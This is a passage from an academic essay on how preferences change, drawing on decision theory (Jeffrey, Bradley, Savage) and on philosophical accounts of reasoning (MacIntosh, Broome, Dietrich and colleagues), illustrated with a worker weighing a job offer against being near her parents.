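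Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing surgery as a final end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. He is replying to the objection that the two reasons must be the same, because choosing something as a final end means regarding it as good in itself. His example is his own writing. He may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university post, but it would be odd to conclude that he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

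Kate's desire for a career doesn't settle which one she should choose. Schmidtz suggests that she compare possible ends by how much each would give her to live for. Jazz guitar does badly, because her friends find her playing intolerable and she would never feel competent at it. Being high on drugs does worse, since it would weaken her ability to pursue or care about anything else. If no option stands out, she can rationally pick one and hope to grow into it, much as someone who needs a car must eventually buy one. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

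### Reasons for having a preference

Kate considers what *wanting* to be a surgeon would do for her, as well as what being one would be like. Ruth has considered only the consequences of having the other job, such as monthly visits, and of acting on her preference, such as giving notice in the middle of a project. But having the preference has consequences too. While Ruth wants the other job, she may be bored at her present one, and her boss may notice, even if the firm withdraws its offer and she never acts on the preference.

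The benefits of having an attitude can be entirely separate from the benefits of acting on it. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, borrows an example from Howard Sobel in which someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. You get the nickel immediately and keep it whether or not you hand over the pencil.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that people may rationally change their preferences for the sake of such benefits. His main case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who care only about their own jail time must each decide whether to confess. Each of them ranks the outcomes as follows, best first:

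1. He confesses and the other stays silent.
2. Both stay silent.
3. Both confess.
4. He stays silent and the other confesses.

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both get their third-best outcome when they could have had their second-best.

Gauthier's solution is for each prisoner to become a constrained maximiser, disposed to stay silent with others who have the same disposition. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argues that this disposition is useful only until the other prisoner has responded by staying silent. After that, a prisoner who still wants less jail time would do better to drop it and confess. If he cannot drop it, he acts against his own preferences and has merely arranged in advance to behave irrationally.

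In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) proposes that the prisoners change their preferences instead. His rule is that a set of preferences P is rational to have if the agent could not satisfy P better by having a different set. The prisoners' original preferences fail this test when each can see what the other prefers before choosing, because two prisoners who care only about jail time will then spend longer in jail than two who have come to care about cooperating.

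The new preferences have to be chosen with some care, because it is not enough for both prisoners to like mutual silence best. Suppose that a prisoner now assigns 40 to both staying silent, 30 to confessing alone, 20 to both confessing and 10 to staying silent alone. If he cannot see the other's choice and thinks silence and confession equally likely, his expected utilities are:

- staying silent: ½ × 40 + ½ × 10 = 25
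- confessing: ½ × 30 + ½ × 20 = 25

So he still has no reason to stay silent. MacIntosh therefore has each prisoner prefer to stay silent with anyone whose preferences match his own, and to confess against anyone who would always confess or always stay silent. Two such prisoners will both stay silent, and each will be doing what he most wants to do. (MacIntosh calls the new preferences moral, which is a little odd given that their owner would happily betray someone who is unconditionally loyal.)

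The rule doesn't allow people to want whatever is easiest to get. A prisoner could not use it to justify learning to love prison, because he wants a shorter sentence when he makes the change, and loving prison would not shorten it. For the same reason, Ruth can't justify no longer caring about her parents merely by pointing out that she would be easier to satisfy.

An obvious objection is that MacIntosh has given the prisoners a reason to make themselves prefer something, which doesn't show that it is any better. The nickel is a reason to get yourself to intend to hand over the pencil, but it is no reason to hand it over. Suppose Ruth's prospective employer paid a bonus to every applicant who truly preferred the job, whether or not they took it. She might then want to prefer it, and might spend a weekend by the sea to encourage herself. But the bonus would not help her decide between the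 new job with monthly visits and her present job with weekly ones, because she could keep the money either way.

MacIntosh grants that the prisoner serves his original preferences by changing them, but not by staying silent afterwards. But he holds that the prisoner's action only has to serve the preferences he has when he acts, and that once his preferences have changed, he has no reason to change them back. A Humean could add that nothing is better or worse apart from what people prefer, and that the objection therefore appeals to a kind of value that doesn't exist. MacIntosh is less sure that his proposal is consistent with objective value.

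The objection doesn't depend on objective value, though. Agents considering an outcome judge it by their other preferences. Staying silent is worse than confessing by the preferences the prisoner started with, once the other prisoner has chosen. Silence looks better to him now only because he has demoted his wish for less jail time. His new preference passes the test because he has changed the standards, and a drug that rearranged his preferences could have changed them too.

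Nuclear deterrence is a more troubling case. In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh discusses Gauthier's arguments about situations in which an agent benefits from intending an action but not from performing it. By MacIntosh's rule, a government that hates mass killing might rationally come to prefer retaliation, because having that preference would deter an attack. If the attack came anyway, the government would now want to kill millions of people, even though the preference had failed to deter the attack, which was the only justification for adopting it.

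Kate's choice is much less open to the objection. Surgery is a good end for her to have because it uses her talents and is hard enough to hold her interest. These are facts about surgery, so she can also give them as reasons for continuing to operate. The nickel has no such connection with the red pencil. The benefits of having a preference can therefore give someone a reason to cultivate it, but that person still has to examine what the preference is for before endorsing it.

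## When does a new belief change a preference by itself?

Suppose the firm also has a small branch in the town where Ruth's parents live, and hasn't said where she would work. Ruth expects to work at the branch, and she wants the job. Then a friend at the firm tells her that the branch is almost full and that most new staff go to the main office, 400 km away. Ruth no longer wants the job. She feels the same about her parents and the work, but now believes she would probably be sent to the main office.

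In decision theory, how much an agent prefers an option depends on what the agent expects it to bring and how much the agent values that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey expressed this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) with a formula for the desirability of a proposition:

des(A) = Σᵢ P(Xᵢ | A) × des(A and Xᵢ)

- A is the proposition to evaluate, here "Ruth takes the new job", and des(A) is its desirability.
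- X₁, X₂ and so on are the ways things might turn out, described so that exactly one of them is true. Ruth needs only two: she works near her parents, or she works far from them.
- P(Xᵢ | A) is the probability of Xᵢ on the supposition that A is true. Here it is how likely Ruth thinks each office is if she takes the job.
- des(A and Xᵢ) is the desirability of A and Xᵢ together, such as having the new job and working far from her parents.
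- Σᵢ means that one multiplies the two numbers for each Xᵢ and adds up the results.

Let the new job near her parents be worth 80 to Ruth, the new job far from them 20, and her present job 50. (So she has now settled how her present job with weekly visits compares with the new job with monthly ones.) At first she thinks the chance of the distant office is 0.2, and after talking to her friend she thinks it is 0.9:

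- before: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68
- after: 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26

She prefers the new job before the conversation and her present job after it. Her preference would switch at a chance of 0.5, where the new job is worth 50. The values 80, 20 and 50 stay the same.

Many economists use a different theory, by the statistician Leonard Savage, which separates the consequences an agent values from the states of the world that help produce them. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that this theory requires the value of a consequence to be the same in every state, and the probability of a state to be the same whatever the agent does. Health insurance can break both conditions, since people may need money more when they are ill and may take less care of themselves once they are insured. Jeffrey's formula allows for this, because it values each outcome together with the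 option and lets the probabilities differ between options. Causal decision theorists object to his use of P(Xᵢ | A), because an action can be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it, but this objection doesn't matter in Ruth's case.

### What stays fixed

A new belief could also change the 20 that Ruth gives to "the new job, far from her parents", because that is not a full description of an outcome. The 20 is an average over whether her parents stay healthy, whether she likes her colleagues and so on. If she learned that her parents were going to spend every winter near the main office, the 20 might rise to 45.

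Perhaps no description is ever full enough to stop new beliefs from changing a preference. Bradley doubts that people have any preferences that no new information would change. He thinks even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, and that people would stop wanting to be rich if their wealth made others envious enough to kill them. The mathematics behind Jeffrey's theory also suggests this. Ethan Bolker proved under what conditions probabilities and desirabilities can represent an agent's preferences, and his theorem assumes that any proposition that could be true can be made more specific.

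Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, therefore uses conditional preferences instead to describe what stays fixed. These are preferences on the supposition that something is true. For example, a dinner guest would rather bring white wine than red if his hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. When he phones and learns that they are serving fish, he adopts the preference he already had on that supposition.

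Ruth's friend has made the distant office likelier without making it certain, so she can't adopt a single conditional preference. For these cases Bradley adds a second principle, that a change in the probabilities of some alternatives should not change how much better one is than another. If he would much rather teach decision theory than introductory logic, a rumour about which course he will get shouldn't alter the size of that preference. The two principles lead to this rule for the new desirability of a proposition A:

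new des(A) = Σᵢ new P(Xᵢ | A) × old des(A and Xᵢ) − k

The sum is Jeffrey's formula with the new probabilities. The number k measures how much better the world has turned out than the agent expected, and is negative if it has turned out worse. It is needed because desirability in Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which depends on what the agent was expecting. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that she will take the new job. Before the conversation her prospects were worth ½ × 68 + ½ × 50 = 59, and afterwards they are worth ½ × 26 + ½ × 50 = 38. So k is −21, and the new desirabilities are 26 + 21 = 47 for the new job and 50 + 21 = 71 for her present one. Keeping her present job has become better news because she now expects less from the alternative. But k is the same for both jobs, so the gap between them is still 24, and Ruth can ignore k when she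 chooses.

Bradley proves that agents whose conditional preferences stay the same must revise their attitudes in this general way or be inconsistent. He says the condition can fail when, for example, someone discovers a snake in the house by stepping on it, since the experience may also change attitudes in ways that don't follow from there being a snake in the house. His rule covers only the changes that follow from what the person has learned.

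A belief can also affect a preference without changing what the agent expects from the preferred outcome itself. Bradley plans to take his children to the park if he gets away from work early. A dry forecast makes getting away early more attractive, because he doesn't want to be in the park in the rain, but it doesn't make getting away any more likely.

### Old fish

In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre give an agent two rankings of possible worlds rather than numbers. One ranks the worlds by how plausible they are, and the other by how good they are. Learning something changes only the plausibility ranking.

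In their example, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate and then learns that it was made with old fish. This person ranks the possible worlds as follows, best first:

1. They eat the sushi, and the fish is fresh.
2. They don't eat the sushi, whether or not the fish is fresh.
3. They eat the sushi, and the fish is old.

They prefer eating if the most plausible world in which they eat ranks above the most plausible world in which they don't. At first the fish is fresh in both worlds, so they prefer to eat. After the discovery it is old in both, so they prefer not to, even though the three-line ranking hasn't changed.

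Unlike Jeffrey's formula, this approach doesn't require people to say how likely or how good anything is. But it leaves out unlikely disasters. If Ruth thought the distant office would make her miserable, and valued it at −200, then even a 0.2 chance of it would reduce the new job's value to 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 200 = 24. If she considered only the more plausible office, she would compare 80 with 50 and take the job.

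Lang and van der Torre also ask whether people can change a preference by learning something they already believed. It seems that they shouldn't, but an abstract case of theirs shows how it can happen. One can fill it in with Ruth. She expects to stay in her present job, and she expects her parents to be content this year. If she left, though, she would expect them to be upset. Her ranking, best first, is:

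1. She leaves, and her parents are content.
2. She stays, and her parents are content.
3. She leaves, and her parents are upset.
4. She stays, and her parents are upset.

At first Ruth prefers to stay, because she compares staying with contented parents and leaving with upset ones. Then her sister, who knows their parents well, assures her that they will be content this year. Ruth already thought so, but only because she was assuming that she would stay. If she now finds every situation in which they are content more plausible than any in which they are upset, she will compare the top two lines and prefer to leave.

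News can change a preference even if it isn't surprising, but only if it changes what the agent expects from at least one of the options. Lang and van der Torre prove that, on reasonable assumptions about how people revise their beliefs, a preference survives if the agent would have expected the news whichever option they took. For the same reason, Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of each outcome given the option, not its overall probability.

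### Beliefs that nobody has put together

These accounts describe agents whose beliefs are consistent both before and after they learn something. Bradley writes that such models represent the mind "at rest", with all its logical inconsistencies resolved. In his later book, he defends the standard theory for people who have thought through everything their judgements imply, and adds that people are rarely in that state.

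Ruth wasn't perfectly coherent when she began to deliberate, because she hadn't yet put her beliefs about the distance and the drive together. If she had been, she would have expected monthly visits as soon as she held both beliefs, and would have had nothing to discover by deliberating.

The same thing can happen with the two offices. Suppose Ruth knows that the branch employs only salespeople and that the job is in engineering, but has never connected these facts and still thinks the chance of the distant office is 0.2. Jeffrey's formula gives 68, the correct value for that chance. But her beliefs imply that she will certainly go to the distant office, which makes the job worth 20. Probability theory implies that 0.2 is a mistake, but it doesn't explain how she could notice the mistake.

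One of Bradley's examples is of this kind. A friend who invites him to lunch always serves either pizza, which he likes, or lasagne, which he can barely stomach. When his wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, he becomes certain that they will have pizza this time, and now wants to go. Bradley correctly uses the example to illustrate a change in probability. But he was at the last lunch, so his wife reminded him of something he already knew, and the formula applies only after he has remembered it and drawn the conclusion.

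In another example, one piece of news reverses a preference twice. Friends invite Bradley to the seaside. He would enjoy the sea and their company, but they are keen sailors, and he would rather stay at home than go sailing, so he declines. Then he hears on the radio that no boats are going out because of high waves. He could now have the company without the sailing, so he wants to go. But his friends have probably heard the news too, and without the sailing they may well not go. He would like being at the seaside alone least of all, so he decides to stay at home.

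He changed his mind between the second decision and the third without hearing anything new, because he looked at the trip from his friends' point of view. Bradley breaks this reasoning into five stages, two of which require estimating what the friends now believe and how likely they are to go. Bradley doubts that any general rule could make these stages precise, and calls the role of judgement here "irreducible".

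### When the values change

Ruth may also change how she values an outcome. Suppose she comes to think that being close to her parents doesn't require weekly visits. The job at the distant office might then be worth 60 to her instead of 20. If the chance of going there is still 0.9, the new job is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62, and she prefers it again. The formula takes these values as inputs, so it doesn't explain why she assigns 20 or 60.

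Lang and van der Torre set such cases aside, including the case of someone who simply grows tired of their favourite mustard. Bradley's general rule lets values change along with beliefs. For example, a woman who decides to get fit may start to look forward to a long walk to work, without changing how much she would like to phone her mother if she takes that walk. The rule works out how her other attitudes should adjust, but it takes the higher value she now places on the walk as an input.

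In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) try to explain some of these changes. In their model, an agent considers only the properties of the options that are "motivationally salient" at the time. The agent also has a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, and prefers the option whose combination of salient properties ranks higher.

Their example is a choice of cakes. The agent ranks four combinations of properties, from best to worst: sweet and healthy, only healthy, only sweet, and neither. If both properties are salient, the agent prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy, but if only sweetness is salient, the agent prefers the sweet one. This change can happen even if the agent knows exactly what is in both cakes all along.

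Ruth might be like this too. Say she ranks seeing her parents every week above living by the sea. While she reads the firm's brochure, she thinks only about the sea, and she prefers the new job. At lunch with her parents on Sunday, she thinks about both, and she prefers her current job. The same model could describe how picturing a Sunday evening in the new town might put her off the new job.

Dietrich and List also apply their model to a version of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in place of prison terms. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players rank outcomes by the sum of whichever payoffs are salient to them. If each thinks only of their own payoff, both defect. If each thinks of both payoffs, both cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 when the other player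 cooperates and from 2 to 3 when the other defects. MacIntosh's prisoners had to adopt new preferences because doing so would benefit them, while these players only have to think about a payoff they already knew about.

*Preference Based on Reasons* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2012) separates the effects of belief and attention more clearly. Someone thinking of buying a fire alarm imagines their home with and without one, and compares the two on separate scales for safety and cost. They prefer the home with the alarm on safety and the home without it on cost. Their preference with both reasons in mind depends on how they combine the scales. Each scale already takes probabilities into account, so the alarm's safety score drops if they learn that it often fails. If they simply remember that they are short of money, neither score changes, but cost now counts as a second reason.

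People seem to test a preference against their other preferences largely by bringing more reasons to mind. But these models treat forgetting a reason the same way as remembering one. If Ruth picks up the brochure again on Monday and stops thinking about her parents, she goes back to preferring the new job, and we can't tell from her ranking that she was thinking more clearly on Sunday. Dietrich and List allow for this by comparing the properties an agent attends to with those the agent ought to attend to, but their model leaves open what further standard determines which properties an agent ought to attend to.

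People can also change how much a reason counts while keeping it in mind. Lang and van der Torre borrow an example from the logician Fenrong Liu, in which Alice is looking for a flat and cares more about price than quality. She then wins ten million dollars and cares more about quality, though she still considers price. In De Jongh and Liu's *Preference, priorities and belief* (2009), preferences follow from a list of properties in order of importance. They can change because the agent's beliefs change or, as apparently happens with Alice, because the order does.

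### Could it all be new information?

Alice's case can also be described differently. If her wealth is part of each outcome, she may always have preferred a cheap flat if she was poor and a good one if she was rich, and has only learned which she is. The economist Gary Becker proposed that fixed tastes, the same for everyone, could explain behaviour in general. Bradley (2008) sets out three models in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*. In the first, which fits Becker's proposal, only the agent's information changes. The second also lets the agent's prior beliefs change, and the third lets basic desires change as well.

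Dietrich and List give several reasons why the first approach won't always work. The agent would need to have already given some probability to every possibility that later mattered, including those that had never occurred to them. They would also need beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely described outcomes, which is psychologically implausible. And learning rules possibilities out for good, so it can't easily explain why people switch back and forth between preferences. This last argument is weaker than the others because it applies only to people who become certain of something. Changes made under Bradley's rule for uncertain evidence can be reversed, as long as no possibility has dropped to a probability of zero.

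Dietrich and List give a better example of a man fighting an addiction to alcohol. He stays out of a bar because he predicts that once he is inside, the wine will make him want to drink. He already knows what wine is like. If he expected only to become better informed in the bar, he would have no reason to avoid it.

When Ruth's friend told her about the branch, the new belief was enough to change her preference, because she already knew how much she would mind the distance and had no further conclusions to draw. In most of her earlier deliberation, she was drawing such conclusions and deciding whether she would accept monthly visits for the sake of the job. Once she has done both, she can use Jeffrey's formula to work out which job she prefers.

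## Can reasoning produce or remove a preference?

Ruth has worked out that the new job is worth 26 to her and her present job 50. Suppose she accepts the sums but still prefers the new job. She thinks that a rational person in her position would prefer to stay, and she would like to be rational. Can she reason from that thought to a preference for staying?

John Broome doubts that reasoning can produce or remove a preference. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he observes that many writers on rationality describe only what it requires, and seem to assume that anyone who knows a requirement can reason their way to meeting it. If that assumption is wrong, there is a gap in the last of Brandom's five steps, where the agent endorses or relinquishes a preference.

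### Requirements and reasoning

Broome thinks of rationality as a kind of order among the attitudes a person has at one time, and of its requirements as conditions on those attitudes. For example, someone who prefers cycling to walking and walking to driving must also prefer cycling to driving. They could meet this requirement by acquiring the third preference or by losing one of the first two, and the requirement doesn't specify which.

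People reason by calling some of their attitudes to mind and forming a new one from them, following a rule that seems right to them. The process has to be conscious, but they don't have to be able to state the rule, and it may be a bad one. A song can make someone want to dance without any reasoning.

When people reason, they think about the contents of their attitudes, not the attitudes themselves. Someone who reasons from the belief that it is raining thinks "it is raining", not "I believe that it is raining". Preferences seem harder to express this way, but Broome, crediting the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, points out that English has the word "rather" for this. Dietrich and Staras (2022) give this example in *Reasoning in attitudes*: "Rather bike than walk. Rather walk than drive. So, rather bike than drive."

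Brandom's agents instead reason from statements such as "I prefer the apple to the pear", which on Broome's account express the agents' beliefs about themselves. If they add that preferences ought not to be circular, they can conclude "I ought not to prefer the peach to the apple". This conclusion is also a belief, and they may be right to hold it but still prefer the peach.

Broome sees several obstacles to getting from a belief of this kind to the preference it recommends. One is that accepting a requirement doesn't give a person a rule for meeting it. Someone might agree that preferences ought to be transitive, yet feel no inclination to move from "rather bike than walk" and "rather walk than drive" to "rather bike than drive". They can't reason themselves into following the rule, either, because believing it would be useful doesn't make its applications seem right to them.

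Ruth could perhaps use a more general rule to go from "rationality requires me to prefer my present job" to an intention to prefer it, but most requirements of rationality don't single out one attitude. The requirement that preferences not go in a circle rules out holding all three preferences about fruit together, but it doesn't rule out any one of them. Even if Ruth knew which preference to have, intending to have it would help only if she could bring it about by a conscious act, as she can raise her arm. Broome's examples of such acts are going to a hypnotist and, in science fiction, taking a pill, and he doesn't count either as reasoning.

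### What kind of attitude is a preference?

Whether people can bring about a preference directly depends on what a preference is. Broome favours the view that it is a belief about betterness, so that Ruth prefers her present job if she believes it is better. This view makes it easy to see how reasoning could produce a preference. Someone who believes that cycling is better than walking, and walking better than driving, can conclude that cycling is better than driving, and so come to prefer it. But Broome doubts that people can give themselves such a belief merely by intending to have it.

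A preference might instead be a comparative desire, as when Ruth wants to stay more than she wants to go. Desires aren't true or false, so it seemed doubtful that revising a preference could be reasoning in the strict sense. Broome's account of reasoning removes this difficulty because it requires only that the person form one attitude from others by a rule that seems right, whether or not those attitudes can be true or false. But Broome again doubts whether people can acquire a comparative desire by intending to.

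Ruth has a better chance of reasoning her way to a preference if a preference is a disposition to choose. Broome discusses "broad preferences", mental states that would typically cause someone to choose one option over another if those were the only two. Some of these states are intentions, and people form intentions simply by deciding. If preferring her present job just meant intending to keep it, Ruth might be able to reason directly from believing that rationality requires this preference to having it. Broome dismisses the notion as artificial. It also leaves out many preferences. People prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico, for example, without being able to intend anything about it.

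Bradley and Hausman regard a preference as an all-things-considered judgement, and Bradley at one point adds that the person must also be disposed to choose accordingly. A judgement is the sort of thing deliberation ought to produce. But Thoma (2019) points out in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* that people can't make this kind of judgement from preferences alone. Someone choosing a boat thinks about price, durability, performance and looks, and may have a clear idea of how much each matters before having any view about which boat to buy. Their reasoning therefore starts from attitudes that are not yet preferences between boats.

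Thoma proposes that an agent's preferences reflect how desirable the options are given all the agent's relevant attitudes, whether or not the agent has judged those options. On this view, Ruth may have preferred her present job before she did any sums. She would then discover her preference by deliberating, and she could be mistaken about it. To change the preference, she would have to change one of the attitudes it depends on.

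### Rules that add attitudes

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, set aside the question of what a preference is, and examine what reasoning could do with one. Their model has four parts:

- An attitude consists of a content and a type, such as belief or intention. A preference has two contents, and (x, y, ≻) stands for preferring x to y.
- A person's constitution, C, is the set of all the attitudes they have at a given time.
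- A requirement is a condition on C.
- A reasoning rule, (P, c), consists of a set of premise attitudes P and a conclusion attitude c. If C contains everything in P, the person adds c to C. Otherwise C stays the same.

In the cycling example, P contains (cycle, walk, ≻) and (walk, drive, ≻), and c is (cycle, drive, ≻). People usually have many rules, and in the model they can keep applying them until no rule adds anything new.

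A set of rules "achieves" a requirement if people who apply the rules always end up meeting it, whatever attitudes they began with. Dietrich and colleagues also want the rules never to turn consistent attitudes into inconsistent ones. They call a person's attitudes consistent if a fully rational person could have all of them, perhaps along with others.

Whether reasoning can achieve a requirement depends on which of three kinds it belongs to:

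- A closedness requirement demands that anyone who has certain attitudes also have a further one. Transitivity is the standard example.
- A consistency requirement forbids having certain attitudes together. For example, nobody may prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a peach and a peach to an apple.
- A completeness requirement demands at least one attitude from a list. For any two options, a person must prefer the first, prefer the second or be indifferent.

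Reasoning can achieve every closedness requirement. Such a requirement demands that anyone who has certain attitudes also has a further one, so a person can meet it by having a rule that leads from those attitudes to the further one. If a fully rational person could have all of Ruth's attitudes, this remains true after she follows these rules, because that person would already have every attitude the rules add.

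This guarantee covers only people who are consistent to begin with. Someone with the circular preferences about fruit prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a peach, so if they reason by transitivity, they come to prefer an apple to a peach. In the same way, they come to prefer a pear to an apple and a peach to a pear. They now prefer each fruit to each of the others, and another round of reasoning will make them prefer an apple to itself. Their preferences then satisfy transitivity but are in a worse state than before.

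### Why reasoning cannot remove the circle

Dietrich and colleagues prove that no set of reasoning rules achieves any consistency requirement. The rules only add attitudes, so someone who starts with a combination of attitudes that the requirement forbids will still have it, however long they reason.

The proof is short because the model assumes the important point, Broome's thesis that reasoning cannot end in the absence of an attitude. His argument for it concerns beliefs. Someone who believes both p and not-p might infer "I ought not to believe p", or even "I do not believe p". Either way they have acquired a belief about themselves, which isn't the same as ceasing to believe p. He thinks automatic mental processes usually prevent contradictory beliefs, but he doesn't describe these processes in much detail.

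Completeness requirements are more complicated, and Ruth had one to meet before she assigned numbers to her options. She had no preference between the new job with monthly visits and her present job with weekly ones, and she could not derive one by transitivity from the preferences she had.

She could have filled the gap with a rule that has no premises, such as "always prefer the new job". This would satisfy the requirement, but it could make her preferences circular. Suppose she also prefers her present job to a year of unpaid leave, and the leave to the new job. Preferring the new job to her present one would then complete a circle. If she had instead reasoned by transitivity from the first two preferences, she would have come to prefer her present job to the new one. So reasoning can fill a gap when a person's other preferences happen to connect the two options.

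Reasoning generally can't fill gaps without risk. Dietrich and colleagues prove that no harmless set of rules can satisfy the completeness requirement if every attitude on the list could clash with something in an otherwise consistent mind, and almost every attitude can. Ruth would need a rule that applies only when she has no preference yet. Broome doesn't allow such a rule, because people reason by calling attitudes to mind, and she can't call to mind an attitude she doesn't have.

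Perhaps rationality doesn't require complete preferences. If nothing in Ruth's attitudes leads to a preference between the two jobs, it seems harsh to call her irrational for lacking one. Dietrich and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, but they think it would go too far to drop every requirement of this kind. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it can't choose. Its preferences are complete, since it is indifferent between the bales and prefers either to starving, but it still needs an intention to go to one of them. Something is plainly wrong if it never forms one.

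Gaps in people's preferences may also explain some of the behaviour that economists attribute to poor reasoning. People often switch from one option to another when a shop or an experimenter presents the same choice differently. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that some of these people have no preference between the options and so have nothing to reason from, which leads them to choose according to the presentation.

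### Why this is not ordinary logic

Logicians have a good model of how people ought to reason with beliefs. If I believe that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is raining, I can conclude that the streets are wet, because the contents of my first two beliefs entail the content of the third. Dietrich and Staras conclude that reasoning with preferences and intentions does not follow entailment.

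Entailment between contents can't explain reasoning that combines different attitudes. Someone who hates the rain and believes that the streets are wet if it is raining doesn't reason their way to hating wet streets. Preferences add a difficulty because each has two contents, the thing preferred and the thing it is preferred to, whereas entailment relates one proposition to another.

Entailment between attitudes doesn't model the reasoning by which someone forms an intention. In logical systems with symbols for "the agent believes" and "the agent intends", believing that one ought to pay taxes may entail intending to pay them. But someone who infers "I intend to pay my taxes" from "I believe that I ought to" discovers an intention rather than forming one. The inference is also reliable only for people who already intend to do what they believe they ought to do. The people who need to reason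 don't yet have the intention, so for them the premise is true and the conclusion false.

Dietrich and Staras also object that people sometimes have a choice of conclusions. In an example they adapt from Broome, you intend to visit Venice, and you believe that you can get there only by boat or by train and that both are equally good. You can reason your way to an intention to take the boat or the train. Your attitudes don't entail either intention, since you could have formed the other. This objection works best for intentions. They admit that convincing examples are harder to find when all the attitudes are of one type, as when people derive preferences only from other preferences.

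In the Venice example, it is also unclear why you don't form both intentions, one after the other. Perhaps you remember that you have already decided on the boat, and stop. Or perhaps you were relying all along on a further premise, the belief that you do not yet intend to take either. You check whether this is true by introspection, which Dietrich and Staras treat as a kind of observation, not as reasoning.

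Brandom's pattern of practical reasoning has a similar gap. Ruth's preference for the new job commits her to signing the contract if she has no competing commitments. On Broome's account, the absence of competing commitments can't serve as a premise, so Ruth would need to believe that she has none. Before she could trust that belief, she would have to search her memory for promises and plans she may have forgotten.

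### Savage and the four gambles

Savage's axioms are supposed to be requirements of rationality, but he once found that his own choices violated them. In May 1952, he presented his theory at a conference in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais, who thought the theory mistaken, asked him to make two choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs Savage's thinking from the account he published two years later.

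In that account, the first choice is between these gambles:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain
- Gamble 2: a 0.1 chance of $2,500,000, a 0.89 chance of $500,000 and a 0.01 chance of nothing

The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: a 0.11 chance of $500,000 and a 0.89 chance of nothing
- Gamble 4: a 0.1 chance of $2,500,000 and a 0.9 chance of nothing

The sums would be roughly ten times as large in 2020 dollars. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. When half a million dollars is guaranteed, even a small risk of getting nothing seems too much to accept for a larger fortune. In the second choice, the chances of winning are nearly the same, so the larger prize looks better.

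No utilities fit both preferences. Let a be the utility of $2,500,000, b the utility of $500,000 and c the utility of getting nothing. If Savage maximises expected utility, then:

- preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means b > 0.1a + 0.89b + 0.01c, and subtracting 0.89b from both sides leaves 0.11b > 0.1a + 0.01c
- preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means 0.1a + 0.9c > 0.11b + 0.89c, and subtracting 0.89c from both sides leaves 0.1a + 0.01c > 0.11b

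The two results contradict each other whatever a, b and c are. Savage could have concluded that his theory was wrong. He thought that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory of how to choose has to study the cases in which it seems to lead them astray, and decide by reflection whether to keep their first impression or follow the theory. So he looked for another way of seeing the gambles, and imagined a lottery with 100 tickets:

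| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Each gamble gives the same chances of the same prizes as before. But the table makes it obvious that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's choice within each pair doesn't affect what he wins. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4. One of Savage's axioms requires people to ignore the tickets on which their two options pay the same, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

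Savage supported this axiom with an informal idea he called the sure-thing principle. He imagined a businessman thinking of buying some property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy, even though he doesn't know who will win.

### How Savage changed his mind

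Dietrich and colleagues divide Savage's change of mind into four stages. They focus on Gambles 3 and 4 because he changed his ranking of those two.

1. Savage still has the preferences he formed at lunch, including the one for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. They came to him immediately, without reasoning.
2. He looks at the table and supposes that one of tickets 1 to 11 will come up. Gamble 3 would then give him $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 4 would give him ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He consults his taste and finds that he would rather have the certain sum. On the other tickets both gambles pay nothing, so he is indifferent. These attitudes also come to him automatically.
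3. He now reasons. Assuming one of tickets 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4. Assuming one of the others, just as well Gamble 3 as Gamble 4. One of tickets 1 to 11 may come up. So, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
4. He has two opposite preferences, one from lunch and one from the table. The one from lunch disappears.

At stage 3 he follows a rule that corresponds to the sure-thing principle. He doesn't think "rationality requires me to prefer Gamble 3", so Broome's doubts about reasoning from a requirement don't apply to him. The principle he satisfies at this stage is a closedness requirement, which he can meet by reasoning.

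Not preferring each of two gambles to the other is a consistency requirement, and reasoning can't achieve it. Savage doesn't say that he reasoned the old preference away. Elsewhere in the same book, he describes noticing that three of his preferences go in a circle. He feels uncomfortable, as he would if he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs, and when he looks at the three together he finds that "at least one of them is not a preference at all". Dietrich and colleagues assume much the same thing happened with the gambles. Savage noticed that the old preference had gone, but no rule had led him to lose it.

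### Why the preference for Gamble 4 gave way

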